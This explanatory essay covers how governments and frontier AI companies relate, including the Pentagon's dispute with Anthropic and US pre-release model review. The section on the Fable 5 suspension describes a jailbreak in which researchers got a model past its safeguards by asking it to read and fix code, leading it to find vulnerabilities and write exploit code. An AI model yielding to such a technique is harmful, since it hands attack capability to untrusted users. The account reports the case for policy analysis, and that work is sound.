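# How governments and AI companies relate in different countries, and whether a state-led project could build frontier AI

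## What is being compared, and what it takes to build a frontier model

Private companies build the most capable AI models, and governments have a growing say in what those companies may do with them. Some governments test models before release, some buy them for their armed forces, and some pay for models of their own. State-firm relations are the laws, contracts, shareholdings and informal pressures through which a government and its companies influence each other.

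In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that public money drove American work in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas the largest drivers of AI today are three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was over $109 billion in 2024. This raises the question of whether a government could lead the building of frontier models itself, as the US government did with the atomic bomb. People who ask this can mean quite different things, and it helps to know first what goes into a model.

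### Frontier models and their inputs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is a company or institute that trains such models. A model can stop being a frontier model without getting worse, because newer models overtake it. On 27 October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, with 58 points. Three weeks later, three newer models had overtaken it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third.

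Chinese companies lead among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run them. These models are well behind the frontier. The best one available to download in October scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

A wider count gives a similar picture of who builds AI models. Of the 95 "notable" models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 87 came from industry and one from academia. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. The count uses a list from the research group Epoch AI, which also includes models for high citation rates or historical significance, so many of them are far from the frontier. No government agency is among the top 20 developers. The closest to one is Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, with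 four models.

Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and money. The chips supply compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Some newer models may have used more, since about half of the notable models have no estimate. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If compute at the frontier keeps growing at that rate, a government that takes three years to get a project running will then need roughly 80 times as much compute to match the frontier as it would have needed at the start.

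Few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and according to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip. The specialised memory comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. So even a government with unlimited money would have to wait for chips or displace another buyer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

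Electricity is a similarly large constraint. AI data centres had about 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to what New York state uses at its peak. Chips accounted for 11.8 of those gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment for the rest. A single training run needs far less power. The runs for xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, two of the largest with published estimates, each drew more than 100 megawatts. Within months, answering users' queries can consume more energy than training the model did, so a state project serving only a few agencies would need less power than a company with a mass market.

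Data may be the input where governments can help most at low cost. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), and in one set of projections from Epoch AI, the supply of human-written text runs out between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that machine-written text can make up the shortfall in the first, largest stage of training, though it helps in later stages. Companies have started to buy licences to use text, as Amazon did from the *New York Times* in 2025. Governments can instead change the rules on using text for training, or make their own records available.

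Unlike the other inputs, researchers can resign. The United States still has more of them than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, most steeply in the last year. According to Segal, China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier researchers.

The other inputs can be bought, within limits. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about three times the federal government's non-defence AI research budget for all of fiscal 2025.

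### Five points of comparison

Countries differ in who owns their AI companies. Private investors own the leading American labs. Public money is more often involved in China, where *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a national AI investment fund that anchors funding rounds for model developers.

A government can influence a model's release without owning the developer. The US government owns no part of Anthropic, yet in 2026 it temporarily restricted access to the company's Fable 5 model. China requires developers to file and register models. A state also has influence as a customer, depending on what it buys and on what terms. US federal agencies committed roughly $7 billion to cloud computing contracts in fiscal 2022, most readily to the few companies whose data centres the labs rely on.

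Governments can also control the movement of staff and capital. An exit control bars people from leaving a country or makes them ask permission first, and investment rules can restrict who invests in a company or buys it. Such rules matter more in AI than in most industries because so much of a lab's value lies in the knowledge and skills of its staff.

The last point is who controls access to chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, which gave Washington some leverage over Chinese labs that it neither owns nor regulates. Smuggling weakens that leverage. Trade data reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

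### Steps of state control

Nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets into government ownership, is the far end of a long range. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sketches a path for the United States that starts with visibility, moves through conditional permission and closer operational ties, and reaches a takeover only if those fail or a crisis comes. A somewhat finer division has six steps:

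1. Reporting duties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defence, to make developers share safety-test results.
2. Testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models with the labs' voluntary cooperation.
3. Conditional release. The US government had access to Fable 5 restricted over a suspected way around its safeguards.
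4. Priority orders. In 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators.
5. Shareholdings. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.
6. Full ownership. Brazil and India set up state-owned enterprises to make computers in the 1970s and 1980s. No leading AI lab is in this position.

The researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, among others, call the middle of this range "soft nationalisation", where the government gains more control over a company's decisions while private investors still own it.

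The order roughly reflects how involved the state formally is in the firm, but its actual influence may not follow that order. A small shareholding without voting power gives a government less influence than a veto over model releases. Governments also skip steps, as the US government did when it bought a stake in Intel while its testing of AI models was still voluntary. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the United States toward greater state involvement: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a training run or release that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It also argues that the Chinese state has less need to seize anything because it can already steer firms through registration rules, security reviews, compute allocation and informal guidance.

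### Building, taking over and steering

A government-led AI megaproject is a very large programme in which a government sets the goal, pays for or gathers the resources, and directs the building of frontier AI. All three are required, so a subsidy for data centres does not count, however large, if the companies decide what to build in them. A big defence contract for an existing model does not count either.

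Arguments about such projects tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence:

- Can a state build frontier AI from scratch? This depends mostly on the inputs: whether it can get the chips and power in time, and whether good researchers will work for it.
- Can it take over companies that already build frontier AI? Here the inputs are in place. The difficulties are legal authority, compensation and keeping the staff.
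- Can it steer the companies without owning them? For this a state needs leverage, and enough knowledge of the technology to use the leverage sensibly.

The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. China's government could presumably take over a leading lab tomorrow, but The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised lab could lose its best researchers, slow down and fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute. Conversely, a country with no prospect of training a frontier model may still be able to set terms for the companies that sell one there.

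### Two ideas from political economy

In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) compared the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India in the 1970s and 1980s, and concluded that the kind of state involvement mattered, not the amount. He argued that states did well when they worked closely with firms but were not controlled by them, a combination he calls embedded autonomy. Autonomy comes from a civil service that recruits on merit and offers long careers, so that officials pursue common goals instead of their own or a favoured company's. Embeddedness comes from many regular ties between officials and businesses. An autonomous state that lacks these ties is short of information and cannot rely on private firms to carry out its plans, while a state that has the ties but lacks autonomy cannot look beyond the interests of the firms it knows.

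Evans also distinguishes four ways states use these capacities. They can police firms, produce goods themselves, help new firms start with tariffs and subsidies, or prod and support existing firms. Korea relied mainly on helping new firms and prodding existing ones, and by the end of the 1980s it had the largest and most robust industry of the three. Brazil and India put more effort into restrictive rules and state-owned producers, which left them little capacity for anything else, although both could claim real successes.

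A government-led AI megaproject closely resembles direct state production, which worked poorly in Brazil and India. That is a reason for some scepticism, but the evidence is weak because it comes from three countries trying to catch up in an industry that already existed elsewhere. Another finding may apply better to frontier AI. As local computer firms grew strong enough to ally with multinationals such as IBM, they needed the state less, and the state lost leverage over them. American AI labs already have that kind of independence and, as Segal notes, they understand their technology better than regulators do.

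The difference between catching up and leading is central to *Strategies of Green Industrial Policy* (Allan and Nahm, 2024), which studies clean energy and related industries, not AI. Allan and Nahm separate two choices: whether a government sets precise targets or leaves the outcome open, and whether officials or firms make the main decisions on technology and investment.

The choice about targets depends on how uncertain the technology's direction is. While China's battery makers were catching up with foreign rivals, the government could copy a known standard, and it subsidised only electric cars whose batteries came from an approved list. Once those makers neared the frontier, the government had no standard left to copy, and a credit scheme launched in 2017 let carmakers choose the technology. Whether government or companies lead depends on how developed the industry is. Britain's government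 took an active part in offshore wind, where it had to create a domestic industry, but expected companies to lead on carbon capture, where the oil and gas business already had suppliers and skills.

Jernite and colleagues draw the broader lesson from this study that uncertain technology and a few dominant firms go together with industry-led policy, and they apply it to AI. The part about dominant firms is more their reading than the study's own finding, which concerns new and mature industries. Either version would lead one to expect industry-led policy in the United States, where the labs are well established and nobody can specify the next frontier model in advance, and policy there has mostly followed the companies. A country with no frontier lab has an industry to create and can aim at a model that someone else has already built, so one would expect its government to set targets and take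 the lead. The study doesn't show whether that approach works, because Allan and Nahm set out to explain what governments choose. They picked their cases to develop a theory, and the European Union's weak response on hydrogen did not fit it.

Market concentration gives companies and governments some power over each other. By Jernite and colleagues' count, the ten largest companies on US stock markets made up 34% of total market value on 30 June 2026, compared with about 20% for a somewhat larger group of AI-related firms in China. All ten US companies were technology firms with major stakes in AI. Companies this large are hard for a government to direct, but there are very few of them, and pressure on one or two can spread through the whole American industry, as it did in 2026 when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic.

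## The United States: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a contract clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and by all accounts liked it. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to work on classified projects. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

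Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could choose a target and launch the strike. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

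In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

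A military operation that month worsened the dispute because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael has not identified anything Anthropic did to stop it.

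### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

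Judge Lin later said that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. They may be less contradictory than that, because a military that depends on a supplier it doesn't trust could try to solve that problem with either measure. But the Pentagon would need a reason for that distrust, and Hegseth did not say at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

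Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

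### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers security. It lets an agency exclude the supplier's products from its own contracts and from the work contractors do for it. Hegseth designated Anthropic twice, under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
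|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in Congress in 2010 about global supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or otherwise "manipulate" |
| Products | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
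| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The panel upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law supports a ban as wide as the one Hegseth announced, and government lawyers retreated from it in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But those assurances concerned the section 3252 designation, the one that no longer stands. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's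 products entirely.

This kind of caution may have cost Anthropic more than the lost Pentagon contracts. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work had nothing to do with defence. If all the measures stood, Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

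### How the courts split

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to temporarily block the designation under the 2018 law. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Since then, the designation has kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts, while other agencies have remained free to buy it.

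In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company bringing such a claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody at the Pentagon mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

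Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, and that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a risk. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, although Michael had warned of back doors. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

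The appeals court applied a broader definition. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. After the dispute over the overseas operation, the Pentagon could not be certain that Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The risk remained even though Anthropic cannot alter installed models, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one in training.

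The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation. It considered any failure to give notice harmless, because Anthropic was able to respond afterwards and Hegseth rejected its response. The court also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than take milder measures, without first examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

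Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

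The two interpretations of the statutes are compatible, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth set his deadline and made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, which suggests that the contract term mattered in its own right. But an official worried only about whether the software would work had little reason to cite the company's behaviour in the press. Both motives were probably present, and if so, much depends on who has to prove which one was decisive.

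Henderson's reading of "manipulate" seems the better one. AI developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition seems to cover all of them. Their only remaining protection would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available, which the majority applied leniently. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

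On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but that is a small number to base a prediction on. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

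### A supplier's veto and a seller's choice

The legal questions stem from a disagreement about who should limit the military use of AI. The government argues that this is a job for Congress, the courts and elected officials, who answer to the public, and that a supplier that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The practical worry is delay. According to Michael, Anthropic's negotiators said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but no commander would want a mission to wait for that call. The Cairo Review expects governments to tolerate such vetoes less as models become strategically indispensable.

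Anthropic answers that a company may decide what it sells. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but declined to supply Claude for two of its many possible uses. It had set those conditions from the start, and the Pentagon had bought Claude on those terms. A developer also knows its own product's failures well. Amodei presented the ban on autonomous warfare largely as a judgement about reliability, so it could presumably change as models improve. The surveillance ban is harder to defend on grounds of reliability. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but the ban rests mainly on the view that existing law is inadequate, which is much closer to the kind of decision the Pentagon says belongs to the government.

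Under both arguments, the Pentagon could buy from someone else. But Claude can also reach the Pentagon inside a contractor's product, so ending the direct contract would not end its dependence on Claude. That is a fair reason to keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, which is roughly what the surviving designation does, but it does not justify telling those contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

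### The terms other labs accepted

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes Anthropic as refusing the "all lawful use" standard "unlike other model-makers". OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly provided for a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His assessment is not neutral, since he runs a competitor and wrote the memo the day he lost the Pentagon as a customer.

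Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

Accepting the clause removes a contractual limit, but it does not settle the majority's worry about restrictions built in during training, because a company could sign and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful orders. The Pentagon can test each new version before using it, as it already did with Claude, though no test covers every situation. The government argued in California that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. The Pentagon faces any such danger from training with its other suppliers too, and relies mostly on their promises to guard against it.

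### What a buyer can and cannot do

The Pentagon mattered little to Anthropic's finances as a direct customer. Even at its full $200 million, the agreement was worth $25 million a quarter, about 0.25% of Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure. The Pentagon had far more power over Anthropic through its contractors, some of which are also Anthropic's customers and cannot afford to lose defence work.

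The Pentagon still did not get Claude without the two bans, which it had asked for. It could use the model on Anthropic's terms or give it up. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the intellectual property rights to modify and upgrade its AI systems. To retrain a model to suit itself, a buyer needs those rights, the model's weights and the expertise to use them.

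The government also had difficulty giving Claude up. Segal notes that the model was supporting American operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Around the same time, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos. The government did not explain to Lin why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

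To Segal, the designation appears to be an attempt to intimidate other technology firms as well as punish Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, which gives that view some support. It is less clear that the designation changed the terms on which other labs sell to the military, because Hegseth had already said on 24 February, before he penalised anyone, that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

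## The United States: government review of models before release

While the Pentagon was trying to stop using Claude, other parts of the US government wanted to examine new models from Anthropic and its competitors before the public could use them. No federal law requires companies to allow this. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models because of a government order, and OpenAI held back one of its own at the government's request.

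### From reporting to testing

President Biden's order of October 2023 required some reporting on large computing clusters as well as safety tests. According to The Cairo Review, the Commerce Department then started work on detailed reporting rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, the law firm Linklaters interprets the revocation as a sign that he wanted to regulate AI more lightly.

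Voluntary testing continued after the reporting requirement ended. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The Trump administration renegotiated them, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can measure capabilities that ordinary users can't access. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The agreements were intended to produce "voluntary product improvements", not to give the government a veto over releases.

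Anthropic's Mythos model changed attitudes in Washington. In April the company decided that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and offered it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic had conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should control those capabilities, since Anthropic restricted Mythos without an order from anyone.

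### The June 2026 order

Officials disagreed about how far to go. CAISI had to take down its May announcement soon after posting it, while the White House was still working on an executive order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him beforehand (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The government review period shrank from 90 days in earlier plans to 30, according to lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq.

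Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The administration completed the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended the briefings.

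**Which models it covers.** Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is classified, but developers can ask whether a model they are building meets it. The framework's definition is vaguer. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither term is clearly defined. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites a source who said the government was basically telling companies "you know what I mean".

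The framework does not cover open-weight models, so it leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary scheme was unlikely to reach those models anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy makes the same point about Moonshot's and Alibaba's models.

The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of testing. It does not mention CAISI, although those agencies must consult NIST, the standards institute CAISI belongs to. The framework spreads the review among various officials, but in practice the Commerce Department has kept a large part of the work. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Commerce managed the reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

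The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the company plans to share it with other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public gets it. Officials asked for versions as close to release as possible. The model stays in high-security storage with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that this early access could address something earlier proposals missed, which is that companies use models internally before releasing them. But if a company submits only a nearly finished model, much of that internal use has probably already happened.

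After a review, the government can share its assessment with the developer and help choose the partners who get early access. The order gives it no power to refuse a release, and the order's section on these reviews may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. These limits only partly protect companies, because agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. An official who learns something alarming in a voluntary review can still respond with export controls, for example.

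The order sets no penalty for companies that decline. The lawyers on Mondaq nevertheless think taking part may prove close to compulsory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

### The suspension of Fable 5

The first test came within days of the order. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. In response to these prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.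 The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five senators later sent to the administration, described the Commerce Department as using "an infrequently used authority". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

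Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards that unlocks a few specific behaviours. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

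Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, Amazon had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, but not that the failure gave attackers anything new. These are a company's tests of its own product, but Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government has not published its account. The Cairo Review suggests that classified intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos might have been a factor, but considers it unlikely to have been the main reason.

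The dispute ended in negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to models and safeguards, and to providing staff and compute for joint testing. It had already been cooperating with the government on such work, so it is unclear how many of these commitments it made in exchange for the lifting of the controls.

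Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the model was still recalled three days after release. Cooperating with the government beforehand therefore does not guarantee that a company will avoid a recall.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

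Accounts differ on how firm the request was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* say he warned Altman not to release it without approval. Altman agreed to the delay, but told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

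CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." That accurately describes the June order. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's model off the market, so it would have been reckless to treat a call from the Commerce Secretary as mere advice.

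### The cryptography requests

By the autumn, officials were also concerned with research inside the labs, well before any product was ready to release. In July, researchers using an earlier Mythos model found a much stronger attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither attack affected systems in use. The more worrying findings remained private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption.

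The administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly because it feared China could steal it. A few days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither report mentions a legal order. The June framework would not have covered such a request, since it deals with access to models before release, not with what a lab may study.

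It is unclear whether all the labs paused. OpenAI seems to have restricted itself somewhat. Faisal cites a report in *The Information* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told staff in mid-November not to use its models on mathematics that might break encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption standards. The papers are unrelated to the weaknesses Anthropic had reported privately, so they don't prove it ignored the NSA.

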